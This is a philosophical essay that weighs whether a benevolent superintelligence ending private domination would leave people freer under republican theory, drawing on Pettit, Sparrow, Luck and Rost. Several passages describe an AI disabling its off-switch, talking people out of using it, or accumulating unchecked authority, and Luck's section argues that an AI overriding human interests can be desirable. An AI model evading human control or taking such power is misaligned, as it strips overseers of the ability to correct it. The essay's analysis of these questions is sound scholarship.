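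The superintelligence could instead take away the power itself. Unlike physical strength, Colin's right to sack Ruth exists only as long as courts, banks and officials treat it as valid. Gädeke makes this point about slavery. A slave may be stronger and cleverer than his master, but the law makes the master his owner. The superintelligence could require an independent tribunal to find a good reason for any dismissal before it takes effect, and it could strike out the clause that lets Colin demand his money back at will. Nobody would then have to watch his correspondence, because a letter firing Ruth would have no legal effect on its own.

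This works well against employers, creditors and slaveholders, whose power is mostly legal or economic. It works less well against physical strength, because the superintelligence could take away a mugger's gun but not a violent husband's strength. Critics of republicanism have pointed out that, if physical strength is a dominating power, a government that wanted to minimise domination ought to make strong people weaker, which few of us would want. A superintelligence that was also unwilling to do this would have to block violent men or keep them away from their victims.

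According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans want to make the master less of a master by curbing either his power or his subjects' dependency on him. The superintelligence could reduce Ruth's dependence on Colin by paying her a living income, clearing her debt, teaching her a trade or finding her a job in the next town.

Pettit supports welfare laws for similar reasons. Some people are born less able to earn a living, and others lose their livelihood when new technology makes their skills redundant. Pettit thinks these people have a complaint they can address to a bystander who is able to put things right, even if nobody intended their misfortune. He has the state in mind, but a superintelligence would be an even more capable bystander. Yudkowsky imagined that the Sysop would offer everyone alive an equal share of the solar system, which in 2001 meant one six-billionth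 each.

With that much wealth, losing her job at the cannery would hardly affect Ruth. Pettit allows that people may need no protection against interference that carries only trivial penalties. Colin could still sack her, but this would no longer give him power over whether she spoke at the meeting. How far this is true depends on what Ruth cares about. If all her friends work at the cannery, or if she is proud of her work, no income will make dismissal trivial. Money also gives little protection against violence. A rich woman's husband can still attack her as she tries to leave, and the mugger can still stop the walker from leaving the park.

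The superintelligence could also try to change Colin's motives. Over many conversations, it might convince him that his workers' opinions are none of his business. This would make him a better master, just as the old "mirror for princes" books were meant to make rulers better by teaching them virtue. Colin was already easygoing, so Ruth might not notice a difference. He would still have the same power over her, because he could sack her if he changed his mind.

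A more drastic method would be to make Colin unable to decide to punish Ruth. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) discusses an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to do something morally atrocious. If it also covered unfair dismissals, Colin could never decide to sack Ruth, however angry he was after the meeting. Pettit (2012) includes checks that put the option of interfering "cognitively off the menu" among those that reduce domination. The God Machine seems to do that, so it would remove Colin's power over Ruth, which persuasion would leave intact.

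But disabling Colin raises the question of whether he is still free. Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a God Machine that acted only against immoral choices could make people unfree. He sees the danger in the power that enhancers have over the people they enhance.

Still, republicans would be wrong to ignore motives. The political theorist Melvin Rogers has studied black American republicans such as David Walker and Maria Stewart, who argued that laws alone could not end a system built on the belief that black people were worth less. They also wanted white Americans to change how they saw and treated black people. Something similar could hold in the cannery on a much smaller scale. If Colin and his friends look down on people who pack fish, a tribunal can save Ruth's job without changing what they think of her, and Gädeke might see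 their attitude as a remnant of systemic domination.

### Protection that could be withdrawn

Suppose the superintelligence relies on blocking. Ruth speaks at every town meeting, and none of Colin's letters takes effect. But the superintelligence could stop protecting her tomorrow, and Colin could then sack her. Does he still dominate her today?

One answer is Pettit's distinction between domination and the risk of it. In his 2026 terms, it is already possible *for* the kind master to whip his slave, but it is only possible *that* a stranger will one day buy the cannery and gain power over Ruth.

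If Colin decided today to punish Ruth, he would fail, because the superintelligence protects her and he cannot make it stop. He may regain his power later, but he cannot interfere now, so by Pettit's standard he no longer dominates her. This seems right. Legislatures can repeal employment and divorce laws, and if only irrevocable protection counted, no law would have freed a worker from her boss or a wife from her husband.

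The protection would be inadequate, though, if the superintelligence allowed a dismissal whenever an owner pleaded eloquently enough, because an eloquent owner would still have power over his workers. It would also be inadequate if it covered only speeches that the superintelligence thought sensible, because Colin could still sack people for ones it thought silly.

Because Pettit requires that dominators know of their power, Ruth's freedom could, oddly, depend on Colin's being mistaken. If the superintelligence secretly stopped watching the cannery, Colin would assume it was still on guard and wouldn't bother to send any letters. On Pettit's account, he wouldn't dominate Ruth until he discovered the truth. Kolodny objects to the awareness requirement partly because people who have such powers are likely to discover them. Pettit agrees, but says this shows only that domination is likely to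 begin, not that it already has.

Colin has lost his power, but the superintelligence may now have it. Kolodny argues, against the republican hope that the people can control the state, that whoever can check a power can also use it. If the people wanted to harm someone, they would only have to lift their check, and the state would then do the harm as their "agent or instrument". In the same way, the superintelligence could get Ruth sacked just by letting one of Colin's letters through.

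Pettit calls this a bad argument because of his account of agency. He defines an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its picture of those circumstances. Some agents, which he calls plan-making agents, can work out a new plan for each of an open-ended range of situations. His example is a local council that does whatever seems best to reduce danger on the roads, in the schools and at the beach. Other groups, which he calls plan-taking teams, have ready-made plans for a limited number of situations and only need to recognise which one they are in. For example, the council's weekend lifeguards have separate drills for swimmers caught in a rip current, swimmers with cramp and swimmers drifting towards sharp rocks.

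Pettit describes the people of a democracy as a plan-taking team because they can act together only on the plans that their institutions give them. Each citizen can play a part because everyone expects the others to play theirs. But no plan tells them all to stop checking the state so that it can persecute someone, and without such a plan, nobody could count on the rest to join in. The people can therefore control how the state is checked, but not whether it is checked. Pettit thinks Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, overlooked this need for a shared plan. La Boétie argued that since a tyrant's subjects keep him in power by paying taxes and obeying him, they must be able to bring him down by stopping. But they would need a plan for stopping together, and they don't have one.

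A group that acts as a plan-taking team can still dominate people. Pettit says the lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Even an unorganised crowd can dominate someone. If a person walks into a café full of hostile racists, and each of them knows the others would back him up if he told the newcomer to get out, the group dominates the newcomer. So Pettit's defence of popular control depends on which plans the people have. He also admits that a people might one day use its democratic plans to go beyond the constitution and withdraw protection from a minority. He treats this as a power the people don't yet have but might acquire, which may defend his theory better than it reassures the minority.

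Even if this defence works for a democracy, it doesn't cover the superintelligence. A voter who wanted the state to persecute Ruth would have to hope that millions of others would cooperate, but the superintelligence could form a plan to ignore Colin's next letter and carry it out alone. It would also know that it could, so Pettit's awareness requirement wouldn't exempt it. Running as a million copies would make little difference if the copies had the same goals, since they could presumably agree on a new plan far more easily than a million voters could.

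Kolodny's argument therefore succeeds against a superintelligence even if it fails against a people. It shows that the superintelligence has the power to get Ruth sacked through Colin, but not that Colin still has that power himself, because he can't decide when the superintelligence will stop blocking him. Reliable blocking does end his domination of Ruth, but it gives the superintelligence power over her choice of whether to speak, and the superintelligence has the same power over everyone else.

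Engineers might try to avoid this by building something closer to a team of lifeguards, with a fixed set of responses and no ability to withhold them. Forethought hopes for roughly this, a provably secure system with a precisely specified remit, and says it would probably oppose the nightwatchman without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only its narrow code. But people look for ways around fixed rules, as Forethought recognises. If Colin can't sack Ruth, he can give her the worst shifts, or tell employers in the next town that she is a troublemaker. A guard that could recognise and defeat each new trick would have to make new plans, which would make it a plan-making agent again. A fixed code might still stop a few crude and serious abuses.

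The superintelligence could also protect Ruth in ways that didn't need its constant attention. If it stopped acting, any block on Colin would end and his power over her would return at once. Her monthly income would stop too, though she would keep her savings and her new trade. But a tribunal staffed by townspeople, with local police to enforce its rulings, could continue without the superintelligence, which would then have to abolish the tribunal, rather than simply stop acting, to put Ruth back under Colin's power. A superintelligence that cared about her independence from Colin would therefore have reason to prefer the tribunal and the savings to guarding her permanently.

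This is harder to arrange for a woman with a violent husband. Money, a quick divorce and a good police force would help her, but the police come only after someone calls them, and no court can take away his physical strength. Stopping him every time would probably require constant surveillance. Partner violence is also by far the largest of the official counts, so many of the people with the most to gain from the superintelligence would depend on it to keep watching.

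## How much domination its own unchecked power creates

People who relied on the superintelligence for protection would depend on it all their lives. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers took control we would survive at their sufferance and, if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet and be taken care of. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this future would be a disaster for human freedom however kind the computers were.

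Sparrow criticises researchers who try to ensure that a superintelligence would be "friendly", meaning that it stays well disposed to humanity. He calls this the problem of making sure that AI does not eat us. He thinks that solving it would still leave us with a master, just as a pet that is free to roam the house still has an owner.

### Sparrow's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

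1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without having to answer to their interests, as they themselves see them.
2. A friendly superintelligence would have the power to interfere in anyone's choices.
3. Its benevolence would not make it answerable to people.
4. Consulting people would not make it answerable either, unless they could stop it when they disagreed.
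5. People could not stop it.
6. So people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.

Premise 1 is Pettit's theory, and hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Premise 3 is aimed at people who think a ruler who always acts in our interests does not dominate us. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and quotes Pettit's view that a decision stops being arbitrary when people can effectively contest it. Suppose the superintelligence stops Ruth from taking a second job at night because it would ruin her health. It may be right about her health, but if she cannot challenge the decision, it has replaced her judgement with its own. In a passage Luck quotes, Pettit calls this kind of paternalism an exemplar of domination.

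Premise 4 deals with a more attractive proposal, which Sparrow takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI would act as an executive rather than a legislature, so people would decide what they wanted and the AI would find the best way to achieve it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to people's reasons, and must lose their power to act if people remain unconvinced. Suppose Ruth's town votes for a new harbour and the superintelligence builds it. If the superintelligence could have ignored the vote, then the vote was only a request that it granted, and the town did not control the outcome.

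In support of premise 5, Sparrow says the ultimate check on governments is citizens' ability to overthrow them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they worry so much about making it friendly. So most of the people Sparrow is criticising already accept this premise.

The citizens of a modern democracy would probably lose a war against their own army, so the power to overthrow a government may seem too much to require. Pettit himself relies mainly on elections, courts and protest, which work partly because governments need people's cooperation. A president who ignored an election would still need soldiers, clerks and power-station workers to keep working. A superintelligence that could do all their jobs would not need them. *Digital Domination* uses Pettit's word "antipower" for the reciprocal power that free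 people have over those who govern them, and people would have none over a superintelligence like this.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He says an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that staring into its security cameras would not reassure us that we were its equals. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. But he takes the test to show whether people *feel* dominated, whereas Pettit asks whether they have good reason for fear or deference. People whose families had lived happily under the superintelligence for generations might feel no fear and still fail Pettit's version. But if nothing people did could make the superintelligence less kind, they would have no reason to flatter it. Sparrow's prediction is therefore a better fit for a superintelligence whose attitude might change.

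Sparrow adds that many women and many employees will recognise the position of AI's pet, because they know what it is like to live with someone who can mess with them at whim. The superintelligence would rescue these same people from husbands and bosses. But he treats the benefits of friendly AI as material goods that we would give up our freedom to get, and doesn't ask whether they might include freedom from other people. He allows that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become AI's pet, though he thinks we should see that prospect as a threat rather than a promise. His argument therefore shows that A, the domination that the superintelligence adds, is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than the domination that the superintelligence removes.

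### The three powers and the tough-luck test

To see what A consists of, it helps to take Pettit's three dominating powers of a state in turn.

The first is "corralling" power, the power to force people to live under the state's rule or to stop them leaving. Pettit doesn't blame any particular state for everyone having to live under some state, which he attributes to historical necessity. Only an invading state forces people in, and a constitution can protect the right to leave. A superintelligence that ruled the whole world would be more like the invader, because nobody lived under it before and its own power would stop anyone from leaving.

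The superintelligence would probably also use this power. In *Sommario per punti*, his point-by-point summary of *Republicanism* for the Italian edition, Pettit (2000) says that dissenters should be able to secede or have the special status of conscientious objectors where public decision-making lacks general credibility. But a violent husband who seceded might take his wife with him. A superintelligence determined to end abuse could hardly let abusers opt out, and it would have to look closely at any community that wanted to leave.

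"Discriminatory" power is the power to treat individuals as the ruler likes, without treating like cases alike. Republics limit it through the rule of law, under which independent judges apply general, stable and public laws. A benevolent superintelligence might treat like cases alike more reliably than any court has, but nothing would force it to. It would also have a good motive for avoiding general laws. Human officials need them partly because they know little about each person and may have favourites. A superintelligence that knew which men were dangerous when drunk could do more good by banning only those men from bars. Its knowledge and kindness would therefore give it reasons to govern case by case, whereas a republic is supposed to govern by law. It could adopt strict rules for itself, but it would still have the power to drop them.

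Discretionary power is the power to choose which laws everyone must live under. Even though the superintelligence would intervene only to stop abuse, exploitation and coercion, it would use this power constantly, because it would have to decide what those words cover. People disagree about whether Colin exploits Ruth by paying her little because she has nowhere else to work, and about whether a strict religious upbringing is coercive. Whatever the superintelligence decided would in effect be the law for everybody, and no one could vote against it or challenge it in court.

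A benevolent superintelligence might therefore never discriminate unfairly, but it would probably have to stop some people from leaving its rule, and it could not end private domination without making laws.

The tough-luck test is harder to apply. Suppose the superintelligence decides that Colin's loans to his workers are exploitative and bans them, just as another packer, Joan, is about to borrow the money for a boat. The test is whether she can see the ban as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will. She seems to have an excellent reason to see it that way, because the superintelligence is benevolent.

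But Pettit proposes the test for systems of popular control, and he says that a decision can pass even if the officials who made it were hostile, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced it without their hostility. A man who finds a prison going up next door therefore doesn't need to know what the minister thinks of him. Joan does need to know what the superintelligence thinks of her, because no procedure constrains its decision to impose the ban, and its goodwill is her only reason to expect fair decisions. The superintelligence therefore seems to fail the test, although it might pass if we considered only what Pettit says about hostility.

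Pettit's summary also helps estimate the size of A. Domination is more intense when the interference is more severe, easier to carry out and more arbitrary, and more extensive when it covers a wider range of choices. Colin can sack Ruth but not imprison her, and if he sacked her he would have to find and train a replacement. Even slaveholders' power had limits, because they had to sleep and their slaves sometimes ran away or poisoned them. The superintelligence could kill, imprison or deceive anyone with almost no effort or risk to itself, and nobody could object effectively. Its power would also extend to every choice that people make. By all these measures, A would be close to the maximum for every person.

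### Control over a ruler whom nobody can understand

Tony Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a large enough gap in ability has to produce domination. This is not obvious, because people sometimes control experts whom they can't understand. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still refuse an operation or change surgeons.

Rost sets six requirements for any AI with a role in government, including non-domination, and would reject any proposal that fails even one. He first applies the requirements to human institutions, to show that they don't rule out everything. His example for non-domination is the European Commission, an unelected body with wide powers to regulate. Experts from the member states examine its measures, the European Parliament can take back powers it has delegated, and courts review the Commission's actions. Some political scientists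 think this still gives European voters too little chance to contest policy. But the checks work fairly well, because the experts, politicians and judges can understand what the Commission is doing.

Rost then imagines a superintelligence with much less authority than the one considered here. A constitution confines it to a specified task, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve it, and must regularly reauthorise it. It also sincerely tries to do its job. Rost concludes that even this superintelligence would dominate people, because experts could no longer evaluate its proposals, courts could not tell when it had exceeded its authority, and voters would not understand what it was doing in their name.

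He adds that the safeguards would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but its governor still has to answer legislators' questions, and the government can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. One check can make up for the weakness of another. Every check on a superintelligence, though, would depend on people's ability to judge its performance for themselves, so losing that ability would weaken all the checks at once.

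The patient doesn't follow the surgeon's reasoning either, but she can ask how many of the surgeon's patients recovered, and surgeons can't usually change what their patients count as a recovery. Rost considers a similar defence of AI rule, based on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People could check this from the authority's record. But Rost worries that a superintelligence would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and that it could anticipate and influence the measures by which people judged it.

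People can fail to understand a ruler without being dominated by it. If they had a working off-switch, they could use it for any reason, even a foolish one, without first understanding the superintelligence's reasoning. The gap in ability matters because it makes such a switch hard to keep. A superintelligence might disable it or talk people out of ever using it, and misleading them would itself be interference.

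Rost also describes how limits might disappear without any deceit. Legislatures that saw the superintelligence do one job well would vote to give it another, and in a crisis it might exceed its powers, succeed, and receive approval afterwards. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies, for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not vastly more able than other Romans, lived in a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. None of this would be true of a superintelligence. An AI that began with limited authority might therefore end up with the unchecked power assumed here.

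Rost thinks Pettit's theory was not designed for a ruler far more capable than everyone else combined, and that philosophers need new theory to work out what popular control would mean in that case. They would need it to decide how much control is enough, but probably not to judge a superintelligence that nobody can check at all, since its power is uncontrolled on any reading. Rost suggests that non-domination might one day rest on something other than people's ability to contest power, such as constraints strong enough to prevent arbitrary interference however capable the AI was. One candidate would be a constraint on what the AI could want.

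### An AI that could never want to do harm

Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He first considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm us. He thinks it would still dominate us, because it could eat us if it wanted to. He then considers an AI whose design makes it *impossible* for it to want to act against humanity's interests, and says that preserving human freedom would require such a design.

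The difference matters because, in Lovett and Pettit's version, republicanism demands that people's protection survive a change in what the powerful want. A defender of the AI can say that its preferences cannot change, so the protection survives every change that could occur. A republican might reply that we imagine a change in a ruler's wishes to find out what the ruler is able to do now, whether or not the change will ever happen. A kind master may never turn hostile, but he is still able to whip his slaves.

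This reply is less convincing if the AI's will could not change. We might say that a mountain could crush the village below it "if it wanted to", but nobody thinks the mountain dominates the villagers. Unlike a mountain, an AI has plans and preferences. But if it could never want to hurt the villagers, whether they get hurt doesn't depend on any decision it makes, just as with the mountain.

Pettit's theory gives this view some support because it exempts agents who don't know that they have the means to interfere. If ignorance can exempt an agent, a permanent inability to form the intention to interfere presumably can too, since ignorance could end at any time. Pettit doesn't discuss such an AI in the 2026 paper, but his exception for agents with something like a deep-seated neurosis also supports the view to some extent.

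One of Sparrow's three doubts about an AI of this sort is that something with fixed limits on its desires may not be an agent, and so may not be truly intelligent. Luck replies that you are presumably unable to form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, and you are still an agent. He grants that a friendly AI might need far more desires ruled out. But religious philosophers have long held that God cannot have immoral or irrational desires, and they don't usually conclude that God is not an agent. The doubt is also an odd one for Sparrow to raise, because on the usual republican view an AI that was not an agent could not dominate anyone.

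He also doubts that we could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He may well be right, and people might never be able to confirm that the limits were in place, because an AI that cannot want to harm them would behave just like one that so far hasn't wanted to. And if its engineers could still change its desires, they would have the power over everybody.

Sparrow's remaining doubt is that an AI with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of our interests, which might differ from our own. I think this is the most important of the three, because an AI that cannot want to harm people may still want to interfere with them. Suppose it decides that sailing alone is too dangerous and stops Joan from buying her boat. It means well and may even be right. But it could have let her buy the boat, it chose not to, and she can do nothing about it. It therefore has unchecked power to interfere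 with her at will, within the limits of what it can regard as good for her.

An inability to will harm would still reduce A considerably. Nobody would be exposed to murder, torture or persecution by the superintelligence, the most severe things it could otherwise do. But it could still overrule people for their own good in any area of life.

Going further would require an AI that could not want to interfere at all, except to stop abuses on a fixed list. Joan would then not need its permission to buy her boat, even in the sense that the kind master's slave needs permission. But that AI would have the same weakness as the guard with a fixed code. If it could revise the list itself, it would again be deciding when to interfere. If it could revise the list only when people told it to, it would be under their control and so would not be an unchecked ruler.

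### Luck's reply

Luck accepts most of Sparrow's argument but disputes how much it matters. He compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. We board planes although they sometimes crash, because we expect to arrive safely. If the best we could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone released after a few traumatic days, we wouldn't board, whatever the odds of a crash. If the best we can hope for from a superintelligence is a bad life under a friendly AI, we likewise needn't work out the chances of anything worse. Luck therefore asks whether life under a friendly AI would be bad.

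Luck runs Sparrow's argument again with God in place of the AI. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence, and might never intervene in the world. God's goodness wouldn't give people control over God. God might consult them before flooding the world, but they couldn't remove God if they objected, and they couldn't look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, it seems to follow that we should not want God to exist either. Luck thinks that anyone who would welcome God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

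A consistent republican could accept the conclusion and object to a monarch in heaven as well as on earth. A believer could also hold that God's dominion is bad insofar as it makes people less free, but that God's existence is still good overall for other reasons, such as eternal life or the defeat of evil. Hoping that a ruler exists also differs from building one. The makers of a superintelligence might put it in charge of other people without asking them, whereas nobody would have put God in charge that way.

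In another example, which avoids religion, Luck imagines an alien civilisation so advanced that it could interfere in our lives whenever it liked, and so wise and kind that it would do so only when that was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. Many people will agree, but perhaps because they think the aliens' own lives are worth living. That reason doesn't show that being at the aliens' mercy is harmless.

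Luck brings in God partly because of Pettit's remark about "god-like" and "machine-like" creatures. Luck grants that the remark may be mere rhetoric, but suggests that it works only because such creatures would be better at establishing a free state than we are. The remark opens the chapter of *Republicanism* called "Checking the Republic" (p. 206), where Pettit tries to answer the worry behind it, that a republic requires too much of human beings. According to his summary, most people are not corrupt but could become so if sufficiently tempted, so a republic should screen candidates for office and use rewards and penalties that don't insult the honest ones.

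The god-like creatures here are better versions of a republic's citizens and officials, not a single ruler. They would sustain the regime Pettit has described, including its courts, elections and divided powers, rather than make it unnecessary. According to the summary, democratic and constitutional institutions would be needed even if people were as virtuous as angels, because their main purpose is to keep arbitrary will out of government. The chapter therefore counts against a benevolent superintelligence with unchecked power, although Pettit might welcome some god-like machines as civil servants.

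Luck finds no relevant difference between God and a friendly AI, then turns to Sparrow's premise that we should want to be free. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that make people rich and decadent. To protect their luxury, people decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

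The second future is plainly better, but Luck points out that the AI dominates us in it. He concludes that we should want an AI that never acts against our interests *for the wrong reasons*, rather than one that never acts against them at all. Similarly, he argues that if the only way to prevent an atrocity is to interfere with terrorist groups or rogue nations in ways they cannot control, then arguably someone should dominate them.

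Republicans can agree about the atrocity and still reject this way of describing it. When a republic jails a terrorist, it interferes with him, but it need not dominate him if he has the same rights as other citizens to vote, appeal and challenge the law. The example of the two futures is harder for them, because humanity as a whole is the wrongdoer and no human voters or judges are left to restrain it. It therefore gives a reason to accept a dominating AI in an extreme emergency, but much less reason to accept one that rules permanently to stop some violent husbands and unfair employers, unless nothing else can stop them.

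Luck also compares the AI to a parent. He cites Anca Gheaus, a philosopher who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it completely would deprive the children of more important things, including good care and intimacy. She thinks parents should raise children in the least dominating way they can. Luck uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He acknowledges that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he doesn't argue that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

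Republicans disagree even about that. In his summary, Pettit says that a republic may give children fewer choices than adults, for their development or protection, but must not tolerate any domination of them. Even if Gheaus is right and Pettit is wrong, a superintelligence's power would differ from a parent's. Parents lose most of their power as their children grow up, and in the meantime teachers, relatives and courts can step in. People would never outgrow the superintelligence's power, and no one could intervene on their behalf.

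From these examples Luck argues that we should want what he calls "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as is compatible with there being a dominator who interferes only when it is right to do so. Such a dominator would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the harm from scolding is too small to justify taking away the parent's freedom. Luck admits that there would be borderline cases, though he expects a superintelligence to find fewer of them than we do.

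On this view, wanting freedom is like wanting salt in soup. Someone who has the right amount has no complaint that they could have had more. But Luck also says that the dominator must weigh the good it does against the *cost* of compromising people's freedom, which suggests that each loss of freedom is bad in itself, even when worth accepting. If so, his disagreement with Sparrow is smaller than it looks, since Sparrow allows that we might sometimes have to accept the bargain.

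Luck says that a friendly superintelligence might turn out very badly, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of dominator. He claims only that if it were the right kind, the resulting loss of freedom would not be what made it bad. He never claims that people would be freer under its rule. Someone who takes a demanding job she loves has less free time, even if she is right not to mind.

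## Adding up domination before and after

Luck may be right that people shouldn't mind living under a friendly superintelligence, but he leaves open whether they would be freer. To find out, we need to compare the domination it removes with the domination it adds, and the result depends on what we count. The superintelligence looks bad if we count the choices in which people are at somebody's mercy, and much better if we count the interference they are likely to suffer. Either way, we have to assume that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, which Kantian republicans deny.

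### Intensity, extent and the total

Pettit measures domination by its intensity and its extent, and one person can be more dominated than another on one measure but less on the other. A husband who would beat his wife for talking to one neighbour, but doesn't care what else she does, has intense power over a single choice. A landlord who can charge his tenants a small fee for visitors, music and bicycles has mild power over several choices. To say whether the wife or the tenants are more dominated, we would need a way to weigh intensity against extent.

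The intensity of domination depends partly on how heavily the law penalizes interference. Moen (2020) points out in *The Republican Dilemma* that Pettit doesn't expect the law to make interference impossible, only to penalize it enough that nobody has a power of "relatively costless interference". An employer who must pay a year's wages for an unfair dismissal therefore dominates his staff less intensely than one who pays nothing. A superintelligence could interfere with anyone and lose nothing by it.

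We also have to decide whether to count people or choices. Pettit gives priority to people. He thinks domination in a minor choice may be bad, but it becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches a person's basic liberties. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues instead that, for most purposes apart from rhetoric, it is better to talk about free choices than free persons. Counting people is simpler, but it hides differences in how dominated they are. If Ruth is at Colin's mercy in five of her basic liberties and a slave is at her master's mercy in all of them, each counts as one dominated person.

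In his 2010 book *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett says that societies are just to the extent that their basic structure minimises the "expected sum total domination" of their present and future members, counting each member's domination equally (quoted by BIEN, a basic income network).

As with Lovett and Pettit's expected non-domination, a ruler's kindness makes no difference to this total.

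Counting future members makes the totals on both sides much larger. One total has to cover everyone the superintelligence would ever rule, because its rule would be permanent. The other has to cover all the private domination it would prevent, which depends on how quickly human societies would otherwise have reformed themselves. If they would have ended most private domination within a century, the superintelligence would save people from about a century of it and then rule their descendants for ever.

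Lovett also has a demanding account of the domination to be added up. As Cotton explains, Lovett thinks that one party dominates another only if they have a social relationship, the weaker party would lose a lot by leaving it, and no effective rules or norms constrain the stronger one. In a social relationship, each party's best choice depends on what the other does. Cotton objects that a factory might pour its waste onto a neighbouring farm whatever the farmer did. On Lovett's account, the factory would then have no social relationship with the farmer, so it couldn't dominate him.

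A superintelligence that took everybody's land and water regardless of how they behaved would likewise dominate nobody, which suggests that something is wrong with the condition. A benevolent superintelligence meets the condition, because it protects people by adjusting its actions to theirs. People also couldn't leave, and no rules would constrain it. Lovett's total therefore has to include its power over everyone.

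### The gentle giant

Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer and Hillel Steiner defend a rival account called pure negative freedom. On this account, people are unfree to do something only if someone else prevents them, or would prevent them if they tried. If a guard will lock the door as soon as a visitor gets up to leave, the visitor is already unfree to leave, even though the door is open.

How free people are overall depends on which actions they can perform in combination, and on how likely others are to stop them. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, gives the example of a highwayman who demands "your money or your life". His victim is free to keep either one but not both. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson similarly hold that people are unfree in proportion to how likely others are to actually interfere with them.

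Republicans object that, on such a view, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their masters. Kramer replies with a story, retold in Moen's *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023), about Barry, a bully who won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled. Grovelling doesn't give Ernest a new freedom, because he was already free to grovel and then eat the apple, and he is still not free to eat it without grovelling. A master whose slaves have to keep him in a good mood therefore takes away a lot of their negative freedom, even if he never touches them.

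Considering likelihood can also reveal differences that a list of legal powers leaves out. Keith Dowding imagines two societies with the same laws, courts and police. In one, women have to keep going to court to get their rights respected, while in the other they seldom need to. The women who spend their time in court can do less with their lives, yet both groups would be equally free if non-domination were only a matter of legal protection. Moen notes that Pettit wants social norms as well as law to protect people.

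The dispute is clearest in Kramer's story of the gentle giant. The giant is so much stronger and cleverer than the other villagers that he could easily become their tyrant. But he loathes company and lives alone in a cave, and the chance that he will ever interfere with anyone is effectively zero. The villagers know this and get on with their lives. By Pettit's definition the giant dominates them all, but Kramer denies that the giant makes anyone significantly less free.

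Quentin Skinner accepts the conclusion that Kramer finds implausible. If the giant can interfere at will and with impunity, Skinner says, the village is "wholly enslaved". Pettit's distinction between domination and the risk of it suggests a milder way to put this. The villagers have almost nothing to fear from the giant, but they still have reason to object to his power over them.

Moen points out that Pettit's own eyeball test creates a problem for this reply. The villagers seem to pass the test, because they have no good reason to fear the giant or defer to him. If passing is enough for freedom, Kramer is right about the village. Otherwise, republicans need another way to say how much protection is enough. Moen adds that institutions strong enough to restrain the giant would limit what people could do, yet make interference no less likely.

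Moen concludes from cases closer to ordinary life that promoting non-domination, as Pettit understands it, amounts in practice to promoting negative freedom. Reliable legal rights let people look one another in the eye, and they also make others less likely to stop them from doing what they want. Republicans could demand stronger protection than the eyeball test does. But citizens would then have to put a lot of effort into watching the powerful, and Moen thinks a state couldn't bring this about while staying neutral between ways of life.

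Moen seems right about ordinary politics, where unchecked people tend to use their power and laws are the main way to stop them. A benevolent superintelligence is more like the giant, because it could make interference very rare while leaving everyone at its mercy. Promoting negative freedom might therefore require building it, while promoting non-domination might require stopping anyone from building it.

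Still, the comparison is slightly too favorable to the superintelligence. Kramer's giant stays in his cave, whereas the superintelligence would be more like a giant who comes down every night to stop the village bully and decides for himself what counts as bullying. Unlike Kramer's villagers, who get nothing from their giant, these villagers would get protection. But the giant would interfere with somebody most nights, and people who disagreed with him about what counts as bullying would have some reason to be careful.

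### A village of a hundred people

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A village has a hundred people with ten basic liberties each, which makes a thousand choices. Thirty villagers each have one private dominator, such as a husband or an employer, who can interfere at will in five of their choices, so 150 choices are dominated. In each of these, the dominator has a 20 per cent chance of interfering in any year. The villagers control their government well enough that it dominates nobody. A superintelligence then ends all the private domination and acquires the power to interfere in all thousand choices.

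If we count the choices in which somebody can interfere at will, domination rises from 150 to 1,000. It also rises if we count people, since the number with a master goes from thirty to a hundred.

If we count expected interference, the villagers start with 30 cases a year, which is 20 per cent of 150. They do better under the superintelligence as long as its yearly chance of interfering in each choice is below 3 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,000 is also 30. If the chance were one in a thousand, the villagers could expect one case a year. The actual chance would depend on whether the superintelligence stayed benevolent.

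We could also count each master separately, so that a choice with two masters counts twice. The total still rises from 150 to 1,000, because each of the thirty has only one master. The total would start at 900 if they had six masters in each of the five choices, and at 1,050 if they had seven. By this measure, the superintelligence reduces domination only if the thirty had at least seven private masters per choice.

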